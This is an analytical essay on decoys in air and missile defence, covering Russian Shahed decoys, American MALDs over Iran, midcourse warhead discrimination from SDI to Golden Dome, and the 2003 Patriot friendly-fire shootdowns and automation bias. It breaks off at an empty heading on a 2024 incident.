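Since 2024 Russia has used decoys mainly to make Ukraine use up missiles and effort. They fly with the Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone of Iranian design that Russia manufactures as the Geran. In November 2024 the Associated Press' *Operation False Target* cited a person familiar with Russian drone production as saying that Russia devised the plan in late 2022 and began making the decoys in 2024. The aim was to leave the enemy in "complete uncertainty" about whether a drone was a weapon or a foam toy.

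The Gerbera decoy is made largely of foam and the Parodiya of plywood. According to Maurin, both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and reflects them back toward their source, so that the decoy looks similar to an armed Shahed on radar. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, told the Associated Press that each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. Requiring human approval does little to help identify decoys, because the person giving it sees the same point as the computer.

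Estimates of the share of drones that are decoys range from under a third to over half. In late 2024, an anonymous Associated Press source and the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhii Beskrestnov both put the share at more than half. Ukrainian News' *Russian armed forces launch about 50% of false targets for air defense*, which relies on air force data, gave up to 50% for a single mass launch. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the remaining 40% were decoys. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung used the same total but calculated 38%.

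The 2026 estimates are similar or slightly lower. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) gave 30–40% for May, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gave 35–40% for large attacks that summer. Maurin's figure in October was 50%, but he was repeating media reports about the whole period since 2024.

Some of this spread is probably real, since the mix varies from night to night and Russia changes its production. But if the air force cannot classify each object in flight, it must rely on wreckage and on what crews saw, which leaves room for guesswork about drones that came down unseen. About 40% is the best-supported figure for the period since late 2025.

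Decoys also make interception rates hard to interpret. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that Ukraine stopped 81% of the drones in December 2025 and that 987 got through. Ukraine could have stopped anywhere from 68% of the 3,065 armed drones, if all 987 were armed, to 100%, if all 987 were decoys. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published total does not narrow the range further.

Ukrainian military intelligence says that Gerbera decoy drones can also carry a warhead, detect air-defence positions and record the hits of other drones (Perepechko, *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts*). In February 2026, Beskrestnov disclosed that Ukrainian specialists had identified the wreckage of a Gerbera that had apparently carried a smaller drone (Litnarovych, 2026, *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy*). The smaller drone was missing from the crash site, so it could have been meant for attack or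 reconnaissance.

Russian drones also help locate air defences, as Israeli drones did in 1982, though by a different method. In late 2023 a Geran was found with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail. According to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, Ukrainian analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position in flight. If the reports stopped early, Russian planners could infer that air defences were near the last position and route later drones around them. By June 2025 nearly all Gerans carried such equipment. An armed drone therefore still provides Russia with information when Ukraine shoots it down, as does a decoy with a live camera.

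Ukraine uses decoys too. Maurin mentions the Spectr, a long-range decoy meant to exhaust Russian air defences, but gives no results. Ukraine has also built dummy Patriot launchers to protect the real ones, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

### American decoys over Iran

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD)* describes the American equivalent, a small jet about 2.8 metres long that an F-16 or B-52 releases in flight. The MALD imitates an American or allied aircraft on radar and has a range of up to 575 miles (925 kilometres). Most of the planned 3,000 are a version that can also jam radars at close range. That version can present false aircraft to one radar and jam another, or keep a radar from forming a track on the real bombers nearby. Ukrainian aircraft have carried MALDs since 2023.

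In September 2026 wreckage provided the clearest evidence yet that American forces were using MALDs against Iran, according to Newdick and Rogoway's *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (2026). The United States and Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences since early that year but had not eliminated them. In March TWZ's *Navy F/A-18's Close Call With An Iranian SAM Highlights Remaining Risks* (2026) warned that road-mobile missile systems were easy to hide and would remain a danger long after the fixed sites were gone. Iran shot down an American F-15E on 3 April.

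Decoys suit this situation because a hidden battery is hardest to find while its radar is off. If an Iranian crew turns on its radar in response to a MALD, American aircraft can record the radar's position and signal even if they do not attack it. Newdick and Rogoway connect the wreckage with this kind of spying. But the wreckage shows only that a MALD flew there and came down, not whether any radar responded or whether the decoy was shot down or ran out of fuel.

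### What a raid costs

A raid of 50 armed Shahed drones and 50 decoys would cost the attacker about $3 million, with about $2.5 million spent on the armed drones and $500,000 on the decoys. This estimate uses the Associated Press figure of about $50,000 for an armed Shahed and $10,000 for a decoy, the upper limit of Maurin's estimate.

According to Maurin, a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and a Sting, a Ukrainian drone that destroys other drones in flight, costs $2,500. The table is based on the assumptions that every missile hits and that it takes two Stings to bring down one object.

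| Defence | Cost per object | Whole raid | Share spent on decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at $3 million | $3 million | $300 million | $150 million |
| Missile at $500,000 | $500,000 | $50 million | $25 million |
| Two Sting drones | $5,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |

Shooting down a decoy with the $500,000 missile costs the defender 50 times what the attacker paid for the decoy. Two Stings cost half as much as the decoy. If Frontliner's price for a Gerbera, $2,000 to $3,000, is right, they cost about twice as much as the decoy. Even at that price, the defender now spends far less on the whole raid than the attacker does.

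Comparing the prices of weapons leaves out the damage an armed drone would do. If *p* is the chance that an object is armed, *D* is the damage it would do if it were, and *c* is the cost of shooting it down, then firing is worthwhile when:

*pD* > *c*

If half the objects are armed and a missile costs $500,000, firing one is worthwhile only if *D* exceeds $1 million, double the threshold without decoys. If the defender uses two Stings instead, the threshold is only $10,000, so shooting at nearly everything makes sense. Over a city, where a mistake can kill people, the defender will want to shoot regardless of the threshold.

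In practice, defenders run short of missiles before they run short of money. Frontliner reports that the manufacturer of the PAC-3, the Patriot missile that Ukraine needs against ballistic missiles, can make at most 52 a month for all its customers, while Russia fires over 100 ballistic missiles a month at Ukraine. If Ukrainian crews fired ten PAC-3s at drones in one night, they would use about a fifth of a month's production. Russia now tries to time its attacks so that drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles reach the same city together, so a crew may have to choose within minutes which to shoot at.

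### What defenders can do about it

Mobile batteries can be dangerous when their crews keep the radar off and rely on reports from elsewhere until an aircraft is close. About two weeks after the Bekaa attack, Syria moved a new battery into Lebanon, and a missile fired from Syrian territory hit an Israeli Phantom loitering in the area. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls this an ambush. Israel struck back at once, and Ivry believes it hit three of four batteries.

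Keeping its radar off protects a battery from anti-radiation missiles but not from cameras. Ivry's drones followed the Syrian batteries by video even when they hid in villages, and his pilots waited for them to leave. FPRI (2026), an American research institute, found that long-endurance American drones were doing similar work over Iran, watching air defences, destroying some and in some cases passing data on others to "shooters". A battery with its radar off also does not shoot at bombers, so an attacker who makes the crews too cautious to switch it on achieves much of what a successful strike would.

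At close range, a camera or a soldier with binoculars can distinguish a foam Gerbera from a Shahed by its size and shape. Distance, weather and haze can make cameras unreliable, according to NDTV's *Explained*. Russia began painting Gerans black in November 2023, which makes them harder to see at night. Cameras also can't distinguish an armed drone from one with the same airframe but no warhead. A Ukrainian air-defence soldier who had seen a drone stuffed with rags and foam told Associated Press that his unit could learn what a drone contained only after shooting it down.

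Jamming satellite navigation affects armed drones and decoys alike and uses up no missiles, so the defender does not need to tell them apart. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some attacks. Russia has responded to jamming by increasing the number of antenna elements from four on the first drones to as many as 16 by the end of 2025.

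Cheap interceptors are the best answer to the cost of decoys, and Russia has responded with faster drones. Its newer jet-powered Gerans reach about 500 kilometres an hour, too fast for the interceptor drones Ukraine had in July 2026, according to Frontliner. A Ukrainian industry official put the share of jet-powered drones at around 15% in June. By August, they made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some attacks, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*.

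Jets' share of the drones still varies widely. They were only 64 of the 433 drones in an attack on the night before 1 November, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026), but 52 of 77 a month later. On that later night, the third in a row, Ukraine seems to have stopped a smaller share of jets than of other drones, according to Vivdych's *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* (2026).

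Faster weapons may make Russia's current decoys less useful, because radar measures speed and a foam drone with a small propeller cannot fly as fast as a jet. If nearly all the fast objects are armed, a Ukrainian crew can save its missiles for them and leave the slow ones to Sting interceptor drones. Russia could build jet-powered decoys, but the engines would make them much more expensive.

The remaining option is to hold fire, which becomes more tempting as interceptors run out. In July 2026 the United States was running short of them while Iran attacked with both drones and ballistic missiles, according to The Intercept's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (2026). Holding fire is sensible when an object is heading for empty ground, but it is riskier against drones that can change course, and many Gerans now carry radio links that let an operator redirect them in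 flight. Some Gerberas also carry warheads, and Russia needs to arm only a few to make it dangerous to ignore any of them.

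## Missile defence: decoys and the software that must sort them

A nuclear warhead spends most of its flight in space, travelling at about 7 kilometres a second, so nobody can tell it from a decoy by eye, as soldiers sometimes can with drones. Radars and infrared sensors have to distinguish it from everything else the missile has released, and computers have to decide which objects to shoot at. In the 1980s, people publicly disputed whether computers could be trusted with that job.

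### Minutes to decide

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from North Korea would reach Boston, 11,000 kilometres away, in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright plume. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute.

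The boost phase is an attractive time to attack a missile because it has not yet released any decoys. But the defender would have to fire an interceptor less than a minute after sensors confirmed the launch, which leaves almost no time for a person to check the computer's output. Interceptors would also have to hit many North Korean missiles over China, so firing by mistake could have very serious consequences.

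The defence has more time in the midcourse phase but faces far more objects. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for the US Congress, examined the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union might have released hundreds of thousands of decoys, and the defence might have had to launch thousands of interceptors within minutes. A person approving 1,000 launches in three minutes would have 0.18 seconds for each.

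The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that people could decide when to put the system on alert, but that it would then run almost completely automatically, so most engagements would have taken place without a human decision. If the enemy had badly spoofed the system, a supervisor who recognised the symptoms quickly might save the rest of the battle by switching the computers to a back-up program. But the supervisor might also misread the situation, and the extra equipment and software could make the whole system less reliable.

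### Why decoys keep up with a warhead

Discrimination is the task of telling warheads from decoys and debris. On Earth a balloon and a cannonball are easy to tell apart by throwing them, but this doesn't work in space. Above the atmosphere, practically the only force on a coasting object is gravity, which accelerates it by:

*a* = *GM*/*r*²

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass of the Earth and *r* is the distance from the Earth's centre. The object's own mass does not appear, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier object, but that object is also harder to accelerate. A balloon and a warhead that leave the missile with the same velocity therefore follow the same path.

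Air resistance separates them. It slows an object by:

*a* = *ρv*²*CA*/2*m*

In this formula *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* is the object's speed, *C* depends on its shape, *A* is its frontal area and *m* is its mass. A balloon with the size and shape of a warhead but a hundredth of its mass slows a hundred times as sharply. But according to the American Physical Society, the atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. A defence that waits until then can protect only a small area around its interceptors, such as one city or base.

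Until then, the sensors must rely on properties such as size, temperature, brightness and tumbling motion. Spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation add to the objects they must sort. The kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that steers into the target, first detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out any shapes until the last few seconds.

How much a measurement *m* helps depends on how much likelier it is to come from a warhead than from a decoy:

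odds after = odds before × *P*(*m* | warhead) / *P*(*m* | decoy)

With one warhead and nine decoys, the odds that any given object is the warhead start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If a certain temperature is three times as likely for a warhead as for a decoy, the odds for an object at that temperature rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the decoys match the warhead in everything the sensors can measure, every reading is equally likely from either, and the probability stays at 10% however good the software is. The attacker can alter both the decoys and the warhead and so largely determines these relative likelihoods, which the defender has to estimate.

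### One warhead and nine decoys

Suppose the defence has four interceptors, each of which hits the object it is aimed at 80% of the time. It faces one warhead and nine matching decoys, and fires at four of the ten objects. The chance of stopping the warhead is:

4/10 × 0.8 = 32%

With ten interceptors, the defence can fire at every object, and its chance of stopping the warhead rises to 80%. The American Physical Society estimates that a current American interceptor costs about $70 million, so firing ten at a single missile would cost about $700 million.

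Firing two interceptors at each of the ten objects raises the chance of destroying the warhead to 96%, but only if the interceptors fail independently. If a shared design flaw causes the misses, the second interceptor will miss whenever the first does, and the chance stays at 80%. The defence could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only if necessary. But to stop early, it would have to know whether it had destroyed the warhead or a decoy.

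Even partial discrimination helps. If the sensors correctly rule out five of the decoys, the four interceptors have only five objects to cover, and the chance of intercepting the warhead doubles to 64%. But an attacker who knows what the software will discard can make the warhead resemble one of the discarded decoys. The chance then falls to zero, which is worse than picking targets at random.

### Whether anyone could trust the software

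President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983 by calling on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The plans involved sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground, connected by battle-management software. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, joined the official panel on the battle-management software and resigned on 28 June 1985. He published the eight short essays he had submitted with his resignation in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

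Parnas argued that software differs from most other engineering products. In an ordinary electrical circuit, for instance, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test some cases and trust those in between. A program can handle one input correctly and fail completely on the next, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Programmers therefore correct mistakes as users find them. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

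A missile defence would have no such period of correction. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could repair a fault. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could make those assumptions wrong on the day of battle.

Parnas did not expect AI to help. He most distrusted AI programs that followed rules of thumb collected from human experts, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematical proof would not solve the problem either, because it can only show that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an attack the enemy had not yet designed. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules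 out verifying even the most complex programs. This answers the claim that the program would be too large to prove correct, but does not solve the specification problem.

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, reported that December. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that software technology could be good enough within several years if the designers chose the right overall structure. It criticised contractors for planning the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an accessory that would account for less than 5% of the cost. It recommended a decentralised system, in which local groups of satellites would fight largely on their own, because tight coordination between them, such as to avoid shooting twice at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20% and make the system much harder to test.

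The Eastport panel agreed that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of American nuclear missiles. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of a large salvo to hit, because a fault in one missile does not usually cause a fault in another. A defence made of nearly independent parts would allow the same inference. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also argued that many small computers with separate programs would be less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one central system.

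This works well against random faults but much less well against decoys. Separate groups of satellites would probably use similar sensors and the same rules for recognising a warhead, so a decoy that fooled one group would tend to fool them all.

Three years later, the Office of Technology Assessment reached a view closer to Parnas's. It saw a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It defined catastrophic failure as losing at least 90% of the system's performance. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. The Office also reported doubts about decentralisation, since a part that has to fight independently needs complicated software of its own.

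The office running SDI replied that the problems were manageable and adequate testing was possible. It noted that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without testing either as a complete system. Neither is a very close comparison, because Minuteman did not have to sort targets and the Navy could keep testing and correcting Aegis at sea.

### Software faults and hostile design

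Parnas argued that the software would contain mistakes that nobody could find before a war. Separately, he argued that an enemy would design its attack around the software's assumptions.

The argument from hidden mistakes is weaker than it was in 1985. Programmers can now simulate far more cases and prove properties of much larger programs. Networks of sensors and interceptors have also worked in combat. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, the American Physical Society estimates, the defenders intercepted 60% to 80% of the about 60 ballistic missiles that had not failed on their own. This is only moderate evidence of how well a defence against ICBMs would work, because Iran gave advance warning and several of the systems involved had been tested and used for years. Most of them also intercept missiles inside the atmosphere, where light decoys do not work.

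Even software without errors can fail to find the warhead if the attacker has removed every difference between warhead and decoys that the sensors could measure. The defender therefore needs sensors that measure something the attacker cannot easily disguise, or must intercept the missile before it releases the warhead and decoys.

The public learned much more about the software than about enemy countermeasures. The Department of Defense agreed to publish the Office of Technology Assessment's full chapter on software, but not its three chapters on countermeasures and on how the system would survive attack. Only a summary of those three chapters' conclusions appeared.

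### The 2000 countermeasures study

The United States never deployed the SDI system, but by 2000 it was planning a smaller one, National Missile Defense, against attacks by tens of missiles. Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) asked in *Countermeasures* whether it would work against an opponent who tried to defeat it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of missile defence, organised the study with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 11 contributors, all physicists or engineers, used only public information. They assumed the defence would have every sensor and interceptor in the full plan, though these would not all be ready until 2010 or later.

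They concluded that any country able to build a long-range missile could also defeat the planned system, even if the United States expected the method. The most important method they examined was anti-simulation. Decoys that look exactly like a warhead are hard to make, so the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy, for example by hiding it in one of many similar balloons. The defence must then shoot at every balloon or risk ignoring the one that holds the warhead.

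Sessler and colleagues thought the attacker's advantage would outweigh American technical superiority. The defence has to choose its sensors and interceptors years in advance, and much of the information about them becomes public, so the attacker can design countermeasures against them. The defence must also work the first time and stop nearly everything, while a nuclear attacker may need only one warhead to get through.

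Critics objected that the study put no limit on the attacker's skill. A country that can build a long-range missile cannot necessarily make decoys that separate cleanly and behave as planned in space, and one that has flown only a few missiles has had little chance to test them. The objection has some merit, but American intelligence agencies had already judged in 1999 that such countries could develop countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

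The Pentagon planned to judge the system's readiness against a threat without credible countermeasures. Four months after the study appeared, the Pentagon (2000) completed an assessment that was cautious even by that standard. Data were limited, planned simulations were not available and several important tests had slipped. The assessment described it as unusual to emphasise a deployment decision four or more years before operational testing was due to begin. It showed that the government's own evaluators thought the evidence was thin, though it did not settle the argument about decoys. President Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor.

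### What the intercept tests measured

President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and ordered a working system by 2004. The result, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. To meet the deadline, the Pentagon installed most of them before any interceptor of the same design had hit a target in a test.

The system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the American Physical Society's 2025 report. The interceptors changed over those years, so the overall rate is only a rough guide to how well the current ones perform. Even if all 20 tests had used the same equipment, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

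The tests provide even less evidence about discrimination. Sessler and colleagues reviewed the flight tests before 2000 and found that whenever the defence had told the mock warhead from the decoys, it had advance information about how they would differ. The American Physical Society found the same pattern in later tests, where the decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the target and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark sky. The system has never faced several missiles at once.

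Simple tests are a reasonable start, because an interceptor that cannot hit a clearly marked target will not hit a disguised one. They measure whether the kill vehicle can steer into an object already identified as the target. The 80% in the interceptor example refers to this ability, and is high compared with the test record.

The defence would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not rule out, to make up for their unreliability. At a 55% hit rate with independent failures, at least one of four interceptors would hit the object about 96% of the time. But 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 objects, so one warhead with ten good decoys would use up the stock.

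The American Physical Society concluded that the system could not be expected to work reliably against any but the simplest attacks within 15 years. Its study is not fully independent of the one from 2000, because the physicist Steve Fetter contributed to both and a co-chair works partly for the Union of Concerned Scientists. But other reviews support its main point. In 2012 the US National Academies called discrimination the hardest challenge for midcourse defence and recommended completely redesigning the system.

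The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, disagreed with the first edition of the report, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). In 2024 the Pentagon's testing office found that the full system had demonstrated that it could stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. This is compatible with most of the physicists' findings. The main disagreement is over how good North Korea's decoys are. American intelligence believes that North Korea has probably developed countermeasures, but the country has not shown them in tests of long-range missiles.

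### Golden Dome in late 2026

On 20 May 2025 President Trump announced a much more ambitious system, Golden Dome. Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* reported a planned cost of $175 billion and a promise that it would be operational before his term ended. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk given to the American Physical Society, described the plan as a departure from the long-standing policy of defending only against a small number of missiles from a country such as North Korea.

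The first stage focuses more narrowly on deterring a strike meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue nation, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) gave the same aims in October. Even a limited attack can involve many objects if each missile carries decoys, so the first stage still needs discrimination.

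Funding was also uncertain. On 11 August, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the head of the programme was publicly appealing for support. Nine days later, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (Aerospace America, 2026) reported that the programme had already committed 90% of its funding.

Plans for interceptors in orbit would revive the boost-phase problem. The American Physical Society calculated that stopping one fast-burning North Korean missile would take at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Stopping ten launched together would take about 16,000. Both figures assume the system fires almost automatically, and they would be higher if it had to wait for a person to decide.

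The programme's first large-scale tests focused on the command software. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Eastport panel had recommended roughly this kind of early software testing in 1985. Such tests can show whether the parts exchange data correctly and quickly, but they can show how well the system finds a warhead only if they include decoys that its designers have not seen. The software was still in development, and Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reported that American forces overseas might eventually use it too.

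Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in this software, mainly to speed up decisions. Speed would be an advantage in the boost phase, and AI could also match interceptors to targets faster than any staff. A model that learns from data also avoids one of Parnas's objections, since it does not need a human expert's rules and may find differences between objects that no person has noticed.

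A machine-learning model needs examples of decoys to train on, but an opponent has good reason to hide its best ones until a war. Developers would have to rely on simulations, which the Pentagon's testing office said in 2021 lagged behind realistic threats in how they represented countermeasures and debris. Real decoys could therefore be unlike those the model was trained on. The outside teams of decoy designers that Sessler and colleagues proposed in 2000 would be a better test, as long as they kept their designs secret from the people training the model.

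## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: false tracks and the people who trusted them

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, its crews apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews' screens showed missiles that did not exist, and they had very little time to decide whether the missiles were real. A spoofer tries to create the same situation, although the inquiries did not blame Iraqi deception.

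### How Patriot labels and engages a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters normally directs several batteries. The computer classifies each track by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers a coded radio challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen.

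Patriot has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode the human is on the loop, meaning the system fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, thinks such a mode made sense for a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

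That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. The engagements were too fast and complicated for a person to direct, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was convinced that the mode worked. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this confidence. The Army kept using automatic mode, shortened training, and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

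### The Tornado, 22 March

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles started tracking it. The symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

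The computer had correctly applied its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had written the criteria to cover such missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough that a jet descending toward the battery met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's challenge, had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. It had passed a check before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 challenges but lacked the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have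 prevented the shooting. It is less clear that the Mode 1 codes would have helped, because a power failure might have disabled the whole transponder.

Checking IFF gave the Patriot crew little protection because the computer had already used the missing reply as evidence that the track was a missile. A single fault aboard the Tornado therefore contributed to the alarm and seemed to confirm it.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have got the crew killed. Patriot crews had learned to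 fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that the crew had followed their rules, and US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British explanation is more complete, because a silent transponder does not by itself make a jet look like a missile. The misidentification also required the broad criteria for classifying missiles, and poor links between units left the crew with no good way to discover the mistake.

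### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

False tracks were still a problem. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database quotes the journalist Robert Riggs, who was in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Some of the supposed missiles were friendly aircraft, and others were tracks with no real object behind them. In another incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

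On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or did not remember, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

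The official summary instead stated that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but did not explain how, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The summary took more than 20 months to appear, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). Hawley's version explains more, and the Army had asked him to study the shootings, but he published it 14 years later. If he is right, IFF could hardly have exposed the mistake, because the track did not belong to any aircraft that could reply.

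An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was unfair and judged the decision with hindsight. The machine had produced the false track, but the fatal step was the director's misunderstanding of the machine. Commanders had added a human check, but it failed because preparing a launcher also allowed it to fire.

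### Why crews believed the screen

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air-defence centre, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. They lose concentration when nothing unusual happens for hours, and lose track of the wider situation when a machine does most of the work. They are then slow to notice a problem and to take over.

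Hawley also found that the Army had made this worse by telling crews to trust Patriot without question and drilling them in fixed procedures instead of giving them difficult cases to work out. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with a person at the controls.

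A machine that is nearly always right can still produce alarms that are often wrong. Suppose the enemy fires *m* missiles and every one triggers an alarm. The radar also tracks *n* friendly flights and labels a share *f* of them as missiles. The share of alarms that are real is:

*m* / (*m* + *nf*)

If the computer mislabels one in 2,000 friendly flights as a missile, 10,000 flights will produce five false alarms. If the enemy also fires five anti-radiation missiles and the computer detects them all, half the alarms are false, even though the computer labelled 99.95% of the friendly flights correctly. If the enemy fires none, every anti-radiation missile alarm is false. Narrower criteria would reduce the mislabelling rate, *f*, as the British board wanted, but could miss an unusual missile.

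By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (about 18%) were against friendly aircraft, far more than crews who thought the system infallible would have expected. The percentage depends partly on how many missiles Iraq fired, so it is a poor measure of how often Patriot mislabelled the friendly aircraft it tracked.

The two shootings are strong evidence that the Army encouraged overreliance on Patriot, but weaker evidence of automation bias in the operators. Hawley's warning is credible because he wrote it 11 years earlier, and one of the Army's lead investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check for an IFF reply, and they followed their rules and training, so their trust in the machine was partly a result of Army policy. The tactical director seems to have been trying to keep control of the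 launch, though he too probably believed the missile was real.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootings and the attack on the radar. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. It called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

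### The Gettysburg, December 2024

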